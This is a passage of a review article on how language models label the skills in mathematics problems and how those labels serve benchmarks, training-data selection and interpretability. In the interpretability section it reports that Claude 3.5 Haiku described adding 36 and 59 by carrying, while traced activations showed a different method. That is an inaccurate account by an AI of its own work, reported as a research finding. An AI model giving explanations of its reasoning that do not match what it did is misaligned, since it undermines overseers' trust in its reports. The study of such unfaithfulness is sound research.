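The best model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.49 on the first measure and 0.14 on the second. Showing the models a few expert lists for other skills raised the second score for five of the seven models, so they can partly learn the intended level of detail from examples. The second score may be too harsh, though. A skill gets no credit unless its similarity to some entry in the classification is at least 0.78, so a sensible skill that is worded unusually can score zero. The study also doesn't cover mathematics, where topic names may be more standardized.

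### One label or several?

The problem about the two cars requires at least three skills: finding a distance from speed and time, adding the speeds of approaching cars, and working with clock times. Suppose a solver correctly finds that the cars need three more hours but adds them to 8:00 instead of 10:00. If the only label is "adding speeds", the wrong answer counts against a skill that the solver used correctly, and the trouble with clock times goes unrecorded.

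Single labels also limit the choice of worked examples, since a model that struggles with clock times would see only problems about approaching cars. He and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing up to five labels per problem. They counted the skills missing from small models' failed answers and found that even models trained extensively on MATH often lacked basic skills such as simple algebra. A single main label would often hide this kind of gap, because almost every competition problem uses some algebra, whatever its main skill. However, the count relies on GPT-4o-mini, which can misjudge closely related skills.

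When a model can give a problem several labels, it is unclear how many it should give. GPT-4.1-mini could choose any number of concepts for the questions used by Cui and colleagues but averaged 1.07, while GPT-4 Turbo chose about three standards per *MathFish* problem. More labels also mean more chances for error. If each label had an 80 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a set of five would be entirely right only about a third of the time. No list is ever complete, because most skills can be divided into smaller ones, as *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) points out.

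### Does a model give the same label again?

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues ran their matching test five times under each of several settings, and the overall score varied by no more than about 1 point. This doesn't show that individual labels were stable. Two runs that each get 80 of 100 questions right could differ on as many as 40 if their errors fall on different questions. A better measure would count how often each question gets the same label. Arda and colleagues came closer to this by measuring the word overlap between two runs, which was 0.73.

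Some differences between runs are only in wording. Wang, Lin and Koedinger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Identifying Knowledge Components*, note that an earlier method produced several slightly different labels for questions that a teacher would label the same way. They merged labels whose embeddings were similar enough. Choosing labels from a fixed catalogue also removes differences in wording, but not disagreement about which skill matters.

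Small changes to a prompt can have larger effects than repeating the same prompt. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini not to call a pair mismatched without clear evidence. When they reversed this instruction, the model caught more near misses but also rejected more correct pairs. Li, Xu and colleagues asked models to check their own positive answers. Phrases such as "are you sure" led the models to reverse their judgement every time, so the researchers had to use neutral wording to get useful corrections.

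Two different models can agree less often than two runs of the same model. *LearnOpt* (2026) used a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to label the same 74 exam questions with the same prompt. They agreed on 50 questions, or 67.6 per cent. About 34 per cent agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.51. The models mostly agreed on which questions called for eliminating wrong options. They differed over whether a question required applying a principle, applying a formula or combining two concepts, and one question can easily involve all three. Even when models agree, the label may be wrong, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

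### Do the labels predict a solver's errors?

Cen, Koedinger and Junker start from a table of skills called a Q-matrix. It has a row for each problem, a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever the problem requires the skill. Researchers can combine a Q-matrix with a record of right and wrong answers to estimate how well each solver has mastered each skill, and then predict results on new problems.

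A small example shows why sensible labels may fail to predict anything. The four problems below can be labelled by the direction of the change (decrease or increase) or by the amount to be found (new or original):

| Problem and correct answer | Decrease | Increase | New amount | Original amount | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $40 coat drops by 25%. What is the new price? ($30) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $30 |
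| After a 25% drop, a coat costs $30. What was the original price? ($40) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $37.50 |
| A town of 800 people grows by 10%. What is the new population? (880) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 880 |
| After growing by 10%, a town has 880 people. What was the original population? (800) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 792 |

The solver takes the percentage of whichever number is given, which works only when that number is the original amount. A teacher could reasonably approve either set of labels, and a model could reproduce either one consistently. But if the problems are labelled by direction, the solver gets one right and one wrong for each skill, so the best prediction for any new problem is a 50 per cent chance of a right answer. The solver gets both "new amount" problems right and both "original amount" problems wrong when they are labelled by the amount to be found.

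Suppose a ticket costs $60 after a 20 per cent rise, and the task is to find the original price ($50). Only the second set of labels predicts that the solver will fail. It would also supply better worked examples, while a single label such as `percentage_calculations` would group all four problems together.

But which set of labels predicts errors better depends on the solver. Someone who misreads every increase as a decrease would solve the two coat problems and fail the two town problems, so the labels for direction would better predict that person's errors. Four answers are also too few to choose between Q-matrices. A test would need many problems and solvers, with some answers held back to check the predictions.

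Most entries in an expert's Q-matrix are 0, so a high rate of agreement with it can be misleading. *MathFish* has 385 standards and an average of 1.66 per problem, so a table of all zeros would match 99.6 per cent of its entries. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT-4o matched experts on most entries, but such a result means little unless the proportion of zeros is known.

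Some tables made with a model's help fit students' answers better than the experts' version. *Curriculum Brain* describes one for a thermodynamics test with 26 questions and about 600 student responses. The table's columns were misconceptions instead of skills. It was also the best of several versions, so some of its advantage may be luck.

The same test works when the solvers are language models. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a model label mathematics questions with 35 abilities, under expert supervision, and recorded the answers of 41 language models. They estimated each model's strength in each ability, then predicted its results on new questions using only the questions' labels. The predictions ranked a question that a model solved above one it failed 80 to 89 per cent of the time within a problem set and 77 to 86 per cent of the time on a different set, compared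 with 50 per cent for guessing.

The labels therefore contain information about which questions are hard, but Zhang and colleagues compared them with very weak alternatives. One used only a model's overall accuracy, so it made the same prediction for every new question and couldn't do better than 50 per cent. The abilities include "multi-step problem solving", which may only mark questions that are hard for every model. To show that the labels capture each model's own strengths and weaknesses, the predictions would have to beat a ranking based on how often the other models fail questions with the same labels.

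In the earlier *MathFish* test against expert labels, GPT-4 rarely found the exact set of standards, but its labels could still separate easier problems from harder ones. Lucy and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the GSM8K test problems with school standards, then had seven models solve them. Larger models did better overall, but accuracy fell in every model family as the grade level of the labels rose. This doesn't show that the individual skill names predicted anything beyond the grade.

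## What happens when the labels are used to write problems and train models?

If skill labels correctly identify the skills that problems require, they should also help researchers write new problems and choose which ones to train a model on. Researchers have tried both since 2024. Three of the four studies below share authors with the original experiment, so they are not fully independent checks of it.

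### Writing problems that need two skills

Shah, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, used the skill catalogue to produce problems harder than those in MATH. They drew two skills at a time, one from prealgebra or algebra and one from another part of MATH, and had a model write a problem that needs both. Their version of the catalogue has 114 labels, from which they removed a few simple ones such as `basic_arithmetic`. The procedure has five steps:

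1. The model checks that the two skills are different enough, using three solved MATH problems for each.
2. It writes a problem that needs both skills.
3. It tries to solve the problem without seeing the skill names, and looks for flaws such as missing information.
4. It judges the problem against seven criteria, one of which is that both skills are necessary. It does this four times, and the majority decides.
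5. It solves the problem four more times. If all four answers differ, the researchers discard the problem.

The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Graduate students then reviewed 813 of the remaining problems and kept 210, which make up a test set called MATH². They had changed the question, the solution or both in 130 of these.

Some of the changes made the problems harder. One original question involved the smallest and largest prime divisors of 15⁴ + 16⁴, which a model can find by calculating the sum (116,161) and factorizing it. A student changed this to adding the two smallest prime divisors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷, which is too large for that approach. Since 23¹⁷ and 17¹⁷ are both odd, their sum is divisible by 2. When two numbers are raised to the same odd power, the sum of the results is divisible by the sum of the original numbers, which here is 40, so 5 is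 also a divisor. Each power leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so 3 isn't a divisor, and the answer is 2 + 5 = 7.

The models' most common failure was to write a problem that barely used one of the skills. Claude 3 Opus was given `ratio_and_proportion` and `geometry`, but wrote a problem that involves no ratio. Two paths, each 1 metre wide, cross a square garden and together cover 36 square metres, and the task is to find the garden's side. The paths overlap in one square metre, so twice the side minus 1 is 36, and the side is 18.5 metres.

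### Accuracy on MATH² and the square of accuracy on MATH

All 25 models that Shah and colleagues tested scored lower on MATH² than on MATH. For most of them, the score on MATH² was close to the square of the score on MATH. A model that solves half of MATH, for instance, would solve about a quarter of MATH².

Independent skills would produce this pattern. Suppose there are N skills, and a model applies skill i correctly with probability sᵢ. If each MATH problem needs one skill, accuracy on MATH is the average of these probabilities, X. If a MATH² problem needs skills i and j, and success with one doesn't affect success with the other, the model solves it with probability sᵢsⱼ. Averaged over random pairs, accuracy on MATH² is then

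Y = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢsⱼ = X²

For example, a model might apply half of the skills correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time, so X is 70 per cent. The four equally common kinds of pair have success rates of 81, 45, 45 and 25 per cent. Their average is 49 per cent, which is the square of 70 per cent.

Shah and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that their problems "genuinely required applying two very distinct skills". If the second skill mattered little, accuracy should fall by less. They also predict that accuracy on problems that require k skills would be near X to the power k.

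However, many MATH problems need several skills, and the square relationship doesn't depend on their needing only one. Suppose a typical MATH problem has m steps and the model gets each one right with probability s. Accuracy on MATH is then sᵐ. If MATH² problems have twice as many steps, accuracy on them is s²ᵐ, which is again the square of accuracy on MATH. The pattern would therefore fit any set of problems about as demanding as two MATH problems in a row.

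MATH's own hardest problems, rated level 5, fit the same pattern. Nobody wrote them by pairing labels, yet for the four models with published scores on both sets, their accuracy is also close to the square:

| Model | MATH | Square of MATH score | MATH² | MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 51.8 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.9 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
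| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 | 67.1 | 64.8 | 67.0 |

All four models' level 5 scores are within 2.1 points of the square, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's MATH² score is 6.5 points below it. Level 5 problems may also combine skills, but a score near the square doesn't show that the labels were responsible for that.

The graduate students' choices also affected the result. They kept only problems they judged difficult enough, sometimes after checking how leading models approached them. GPT-4 Turbo solved 57.7 per cent of the problems the students had left unmodified and 30.0 per cent of those they had modified. If the students had modified fewer problems, its overall score would probably have been above the square.

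The explanation also requires both sets to have the same mix of skills. Shah and colleagues selected 2,983 MATH problems to match the mix in MATH², and all five models they tested scored slightly higher on this selection than on MATH as a whole. The squares of these higher scores overestimate all five models' scores on MATH², by 1 to 7 points. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored 75.2 per cent on the matched selection. The square of this is 56.6 per cent, but the model scored 49.5 per cent on MATH².

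He and colleagues later reported scores for three small models on both sets, which allows a separate check:

| Model | MATH | Square of MATH score | MATH² | Standard error of MATH² score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 19.4 | 21.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.8 | 31.1 | 34.8 | 3.3 |

All three models scored slightly above the square, by at most a little more than one standard error. The scores are consistent with a square, though a power of 1.8 would fit them better. The two are hard to tell apart with only 210 problems.

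Some models trained for long reasoning did better than the square predicts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.4 per cent, compared with a predicted 52.9 per cent, a gap of about three standard errors. Shah and colleagues suggest that such training improves generalization. Alternatively, a model that checks its work may recover from some mistakes, so a failure with one skill doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

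A more direct test would use the labels on each problem. If a model solves 90 per cent of problems with one skill and 40 per cent with another, it should solve about 36 per cent of the problems that combine them. Checking this pair by pair would show whether the labels predict which MATH² problems a model fails. The average score can't show this, because it would be the same if someone shuffled the labels.

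Shah and colleagues also used MATH² problems as worked examples for MATH problems, matched by skill. Llama 3.1 70B scored 60.2 per cent with four MATH² examples and 53.4 per cent with skill-matched examples from MATH. GPT-4o scored slightly lower with the MATH² examples (77.3 per cent against 77.8). Since both kinds of example share a skill with the new problem, the comparison tests the quality of the problems more than the value of the labels. Without any examples, Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.1 per cent and GPT-4o 77.5 per cent, but these scores are for the full test set, while the others are for a version with 364 problems removed. The examples may therefore have helped these two models little or not at all.

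### Training a model on the skills it lacks

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on selected examples, which changes its parameters. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, by He and colleagues, uses skill labels to select the examples. The student models, the ones being trained, were the three small models in the last table. Ordinary fine-tuning on MATH did little to improve them. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 44.0 to 44.8 per cent, and Qwen2.5 3B fell from 55.8 to 50.0.

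The skill-based method has four steps:

1. The student answers 1,000 MATH problems, and the researchers use the reward-model rule from *AdaptMI* to select 500 that it found difficult.
2. A teacher model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the student's answers to these problems and names the missing skills, usually two or three per answer.
3. For each missing skill, the researchers draw five training problems with that label. A skill that is missing from many answers therefore gets more practice.
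4. They fine-tune the student on 9,500 pairs of problems and solutions from this selection.

In a second version, the teacher writes new problems for each missing skill, using three existing problems as examples. It also writes three solutions to each new problem, and the researchers keep the problem only if at least two solutions have the same answer.

The main comparison is with selection by embedding similarity. It starts from the student's difficult problems too, but draws the five training problems most similar to each one. Both methods use 9,500 pairs and about 4,000 different problems, so the amount of data can't explain a difference between them. He and colleagues then tested the students on the 4,000 MATH test problems that they had not used in step 1:

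| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.0 | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| Random selection | 27.8 | 45.2 | 56.6 |
| Selected by similarity | 27.4 | 46.0 | 57.5 |
| Selected by missing skill | 32.4 | 51.5 | 58.4 |
| New problems, by similarity | 28.4 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| New problems, by missing skill | 34.5 | 50.2 | 59.4 |

When the researchers selected existing problems, the missing-skill method beat similarity by 5.0 and 5.5 points for the two Llama models, or about five standard errors. For Qwen2.5 3B, the gap was 0.9 points, less than one standard error. With new problems, the gap was larger for Qwen2.5 3B, at 3.0 points, than for Llama 3.2 3B, at 1.4. The standard errors account only for the choice of test problems. Repeating the training could also change the scores, and He and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each method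 according to its accuracy on MATH.

The Llama results are good evidence that the labels add something beyond similar wording. One of the researchers' cases illustrates what this could be. A circle passes through the two foci of the ellipse kx² + y² = 1, where k > 1, and touches the ellipse at two points on the x-axis. The task is to find k. The student reached the equation √(k − 1)/√k = 1/√k, which gives k = 2, but simplified it wrongly and concluded that any value of k would work.

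Relying on similarity leads to more problems about ellipses, while using the teacher's label, solving equations, leads to practice with the step that failed. A teacher could reasonably have named both skills, because the student had also swapped the ellipse's two axes, which He and colleagues marked as correct.

This example also shows that the two methods differ in more than their use of labels. The teacher reads the student's wrong answer, but the similarity method uses only the question. Part of the gain could therefore come from diagnosing the mistake, with or without a label from the catalogue. To test this, researchers could have the teacher describe each mistake in its own words, then choose the training problems most similar to that description.

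The three student models may also have needed much the same practice, since most of the frequently missing skills, such as basic algebra, were common to all of them. Giving every student the same extra algebra practice might have worked as well as using a profile of each one's weaknesses. Training one student on practice chosen from another's profile would test this.

The teacher's labels are not very reliable, either. When He and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check its own lists of missing skills, it marked 70 per cent of its predictions as correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named only 43 per cent of the same skills. The labels may still be good enough to shift the training data towards basic algebra, even if many of them are wrong.

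The advantage over similarity mostly shrank for Llama 3.2 3B when fine-tuning was followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The gap between selecting existing problems by skill and selecting them by similarity fell from 5.5 to 1.8 points. For Qwen2.5 3B, that gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points, but reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 61.6 per cent, only 1.2 points below the skill-based version.

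He and colleagues also report gains on other tests, including the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The 2024 and 2025 AIME sets have only 30 problems each. After training on problems selected by missing skill, Llama 3.2 3B went from solving 10 problems (33.3 per cent) to 13 (43.3 per cent) on the 2024 set, and from five to seven on the 2025 set. A problem counts as solved if any of 64 attempts is correct, so these scores don't show how often a single attempt would succeed.

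The two small AIME sets have a large effect on the average gains. With newly written problems, Llama 3.2 3B improved by 6.7 points on average over nine test columns, and the AIME sets account for a third of that.

### Turning solutions into reusable procedures

A label identifies what a problem is about but doesn't explain how to solve it. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a model write a short instruction to go with each skill name, and they call each pair a "behavior". One behavior, `behavior_inradius_calculation`, contains the formula missing from GPT-4's long label for the inscribed-circle problem.

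DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B writes these procedures from its own solutions. It solves a problem, then reviews the solution for errors and for procedures that would have made it shorter or more reliable. It turns the review into a list of procedure names and instructions, which the researchers add to a "handbook". They include procedures from both correct and incorrect solutions.

Another entry in the handbook is to add the probabilities of two events and subtract the probability that both happen. One problem is to find the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5. Each die shows a 5 with probability 1/6, and both do so with probability 1/36, so the answer is 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/36 = 11/36. The model started to add the two cases, which would have counted the double 5 twice, then cited the procedure to correct this.

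Didolkar and colleagues first tested whether the handbook shortens solutions to new problems. For MATH, they built a handbook of 785 procedures from 1,000 training problems. With each new problem, they gave the model the procedures from that problem's human-assigned subject. For the 2024 and 2025 AIME, they collected 1,457 procedures from 60 older AIME problems and chose 40 for each new problem by embedding similarity. Qwen3-32B and the model that wrote the handbook attempted the problems.

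The models used up to 46 per cent fewer tokens (the words or word fragments they generate) with similar or better accuracy. This reduction doesn't count the procedures, which make the prompt longer, though a model processes a prompt faster than it writes an answer. Didolkar and colleagues show the accuracies in charts without listing them. They say the main gain at the largest token limits is shorter solutions, with accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

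This experiment gives little evidence about skill labels, because the researchers chose the procedures by subject or similarity. The baseline prompt had no hints, so the results don't show whether relevant procedures work better than random ones, or whether the names help beyond the instructions. The instructions may help only by saving the model from deriving familiar formulas again.

In a second experiment, the model used procedures from its own earlier attempts at the same AIME problem. Didolkar and colleagues compared this with having the model criticize and revise an earlier solution. Accuracy was up to 10 per cent higher with the procedures, although the solutions were longer. The procedures came from 16 earlier attempts, while the revision started from one, so some of the gain could come from the additional attempts.

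The third experiment is a better test of whether the choice of data matters. Didolkar and colleagues fine-tuned four models on two sets of solutions to the same problems. The model that wrote the handbook wrote both sets, one with the relevant procedures in its prompt and one without. The fine-tuned models never saw the procedures as separate hints, in training or in the test. Those trained on the solutions written with the procedures generally scored higher on AIME and wrote shorter solutions.

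This gain could come from learning to write briefly as well as from learning the procedures. The solutions written with procedures were probably shorter, as in the first experiment, and the researchers cut off each test answer after between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, so a student that had learned to write briefly would finish more often. Better-chosen problems can't explain the gain, because both sets contain the same problems. More correct solutions are also unlikely to explain it, since 44.4 per cent of the first set had the right answer and 42.7 per cent of the second. Training on solutions of equal length would help to separate the effect of brevity from that of the procedures.

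### Selecting solutions by a stronger model

In distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns from solutions written by a stronger one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, started with 100,000 problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved. Qwen2.5-32B labelled the problems with skills from an existing tree, working from broad skills to narrow ones. The researchers then selected 1,000 problems, weighting each skill by 1 divided by the student's accuracy on it. A skill with 40 per cent accuracy was therefore twice as likely to be drawn as one with 80 per cent.

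They also placed the labels before each solution in the form of a chain, such as "Mathematics → Probability → Bayes' theorem". The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem:

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| Random problems | 66.8 | 68.1 |
| Random problems with skill chains | 67.6 | 69.4 |
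| Selected by weak skills | 67.3 | 68.5 |
| Selected by weak skills, with skill chains | 68.4 | 69.5 |

Choosing problems by weak skills and including the chains gained 1.6 points over random problems for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger, Qwen3-8B. Selection alone gained 0.5 and 0.4 points, and chains alone gained 0.8 and 1.3, so selection added only 0.1 points for Qwen3-8B once the chains were present.

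The gain from selection is small enough to be due to chance. For Qwen3-4B, almost all of it comes from the 2024 AIME, where accuracy rose from 60.1 to 62.5 per cent, or six more correct answers out of 240 attempts at the same 30 problems.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the skill tree with a different one, selection alone raised the smaller model's score by 1.4 points and the larger model's by 0.7. The method therefore doesn't seem to depend on one particular set of labels, but it is still unclear how much the labels' content matters.

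The chains test the labels' content more directly, because adding them doesn't change which problems the student sees. In a separate comparison on four of the problem sets, Qwen3-4B scored 71.9 per cent without labels, 72.2 with only the broadest ones, 72.7 with only the narrowest and 72.9 with the full chain. We would expect this order if specific labels helped, but the differences are too small to rely on. Zhang and colleagues did not test chains with the wrong labels. That test would show whether the student learns from the skill names or only benefits from starting its solution with a short heading.

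## Do the named skills match what happens inside the model?

Skill labels can help researchers choose worked examples and training problems even if they don't describe how a model solves a problem. The labelling model reads a problem and writes a skill name that fits the text. The solving model reads the same text and computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, to reach an answer, and the label does not record them. The two are often different models, and when GPT-4 did both jobs, it labelled and solved each problem in separate runs.

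Researchers have to examine a model's activations to compare the skill it names with the computation it performs. Much of this work concerns simple arithmetic, where the answer is a single number and there are several known ways to reach it.

### Adding 36 and 59

The clearest mismatch comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how it adds 36 and 59, and found two paths that run in parallel:

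- One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at a sum near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ends in 5.

Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The next closest, 85, is 7 away, so the estimate can be a few units off without causing a mistake.

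When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer conversation and found the same two paths, so it had not switched to carrying. The model's explanation was correct that 6 and 9 give a final 5, but the trace contained no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens digits.

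Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition differently from how it learned to add. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, while its method of adding developed as training adjusted its parameters to improve its predictions. The explanations therefore need not match the method it uses.

A skill label that names a method could be wrong in the same way. The label `addition` is correct for 36 + 59 however the model gets the answer, but "addition with carrying" would describe the method taught in school rather than the one Claude used.

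However, Claude gave its answer in one word, whereas GPT-4 wrote out its solutions to the MATH problems and could build on its earlier steps. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, carrying might have been part of how it reached 95. A skill label can therefore describe a written solution more accurately than it describes the computation that produces each word.

### How researchers trace a calculation

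A model's layers contain units called neurons, each of which computes one activation. Neurons are hard to interpret because the same one often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way round this, which the study of Claude uses in four steps:

1. The researchers train a "replacement model" to approximate the neurons' output with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6.
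2. For one prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer. This gives an attribution graph, with features as points and their effects as arrows.
3. They remove the weakest points and arrows and group related features by hand.
4. They suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

One of these checks involved a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995, and the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active just before the model predicted the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. The same 6-and-9 feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and probably lasted 39 minutes. A model that labelled these passages from their text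 might never mention addition.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. The replacement model only approximates the original, and it takes as given how the original moves information between words. The addition case is good evidence that a model's explanation can differ from its computation, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

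### Narrow rules and number circles

Researchers have found other unfamiliar methods in open models. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four of these models and concluded that the models calculate with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron in Llama 3 8B makes all answers between 150 and 180 more likely. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron has a small effect, but together they make 158 the most likely answer.

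About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers sorted 91 per cent of these neurons by type of rule. When they switched off the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on the problems that type should affect, and by less on other problems. They defined the types by looking for patterns that people can recognize, so the model may not divide its work in quite the same way.

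Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the labels `addition` and `subtraction` correspond to partly different sets of neurons, with many neurons in common.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The models represent a number by its size and by its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number a is at the angle 2πa/T, so numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a position. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. For 36 + 59, this gives:

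| Period of the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What this shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | start | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 turn | 4/5 turn | start | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 turn | 9/10 turn | 5/10 turn | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 turn | 59/100 turn | 95/100 turn | It is 95, if read exactly |

Even if the model gets only a rough value from the largest circle, the smaller circles still determine the last digit. This method resembles the two paths in Claude and also involves no carrying.

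To test the idea, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's activations in GPT-J, an older open model, with values calculated from its size and circle positions. For addition, this had up to 86 per cent of the effect of using the real activations. For multiplying by 1.5, it had only 66 per cent, so the circles are not the whole representation. The researchers also couldn't find the step that combines the angles. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as

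cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but they could not isolate it.

The two accounts overlap. Some of the narrow rules respond to remainders, such as whether a number is even, and the circles also represent remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the most influential neurons in GPT-J respond periodically as the numbers increase. So part of the disagreement is about whether to call the result one algorithm or many rules.

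Later studies suggest that the method varies between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that whether a model trained only on addition develops circular representations depends on how it splits numbers into pieces. If the model produces a long sum in several pieces, each piece requires a remainder, which encourages circular representations. If the whole sum is one piece, other methods work too.

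Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, looked for traces of these methods in multiplication errors. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was odd or even like the correct one 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent by chance. For 47 × 68, which is 3,196, a mistake like 3,176 would be much more likely than 3,186. We would expect this if the model tracks whether a digit is even separately from its exact value. But Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern, and the researchers did not examine any model's activations.

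Bolton and colleagues also describe a 2026 study of ten-digit addition by Wen and colleagues, in which wrong digits were often off by one. Wen and colleagues attribute these errors to noise pushing a carry signal over the boundary between two digits. Some models may therefore do something like carrying on longer sums, even though Claude's trace for 36 + 59 did not show it. The label `addition` would be the same whether or not a model carried.

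### Skills taken from the activations

The skill catalogue consists of ordinary mathematical terms. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, argue that researchers who want to change a model's behaviour should derive skills from its activations instead. Their method, AutoSkill, has four steps:

1. The model reads 50,000 solutions to mathematics problems.
2. For each solution, the researchers average the activations over all its words, which gives one long list of numbers.
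3. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
4. GPT-5 reads the solutions at the two ends of each direction and describes how they differ.

In Llama 3 8B, the first direction runs from calculus worked out in symbols to conceptual arguments about discrete objects such as graphs. The second runs from elementary calculation to advanced theory, and the third from short arithmetic answers to long proofs. These directions reflect a solution's style as much as its topic, while the labels in the MATH catalogue are mostly topics.

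Kang and colleagues also marked the solutions by mathematical subject. Number theory and calculus separated fairly well along the weaker of the two main directions, but no subjects separated along the stronger one. The researchers conclude that human categories miss the most prominent pattern in the activations. But the comparison used broad subjects, so it doesn't show whether finer skill labels would match the activations better. Averaging the activations over a whole solution may also favour features of style, such as the amount of notation.

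These directions may also not reflect the model's own skills, because the activations come from Llama reading finished solutions by stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1. Llama might represent a problem differently while solving it.

### Choosing training data by direction

To choose training data, Kang and colleagues first ran pilots, fine-tuning the model on 1,000 solutions from each end of each direction. They then trained the model on the solutions closest to the most promising end. Across the 20 ends of Llama's ten directions, the pilot results correlated with those of full training at 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match.

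For Qwen2.5 3B, they also compared this with two sets of training data from He and colleagues' skill-targeted method, which uses human-readable labels. The tests were MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, along with GSM8K and problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC):

| Model and training data | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 25,000 random solutions | 41.38 | 69.00 | 11.75 |
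| Llama 3 8B, 25,000 by direction | 49.25 | 70.75 | 15.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 10,000 random solutions | 50.00 | 86.00 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, existing problems by skill label | 31.00 | 49.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, new problems by skill label | 59.00 | 85.00 | 25.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 10,000 by direction | 60.75 | 84.50 | 28.01 |

The abstract's improvements of "up to 20% on MATH-500 and 41% on AMC" are relative to the scores with random solutions. The largest gains in the table are 10.75 points on MATH-500 and 8 points on AMC.

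Selecting problems by direction did slightly better than selecting new problems by skill label on MATH-500 and AMC, and slightly worse on GSM8K. The gap on MATH-500 is 1.75 points, with a standard error of about 3, so it could easily be due to chance.

The solutions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using labels rather than directions. The existing problems came with short solutions from MATH, GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions to the new ones, and the direction method chose from long solutions by reasoning models. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the type of solution may matter as much as the skills. The low score for existing problems probably reflects the type of solution, since the same kind of selection slightly improved Qwen2.5 3B in He and colleagues' experiment. A fairer test would label the same 50,000 solutions with skill names, then select from them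 by label and by direction.

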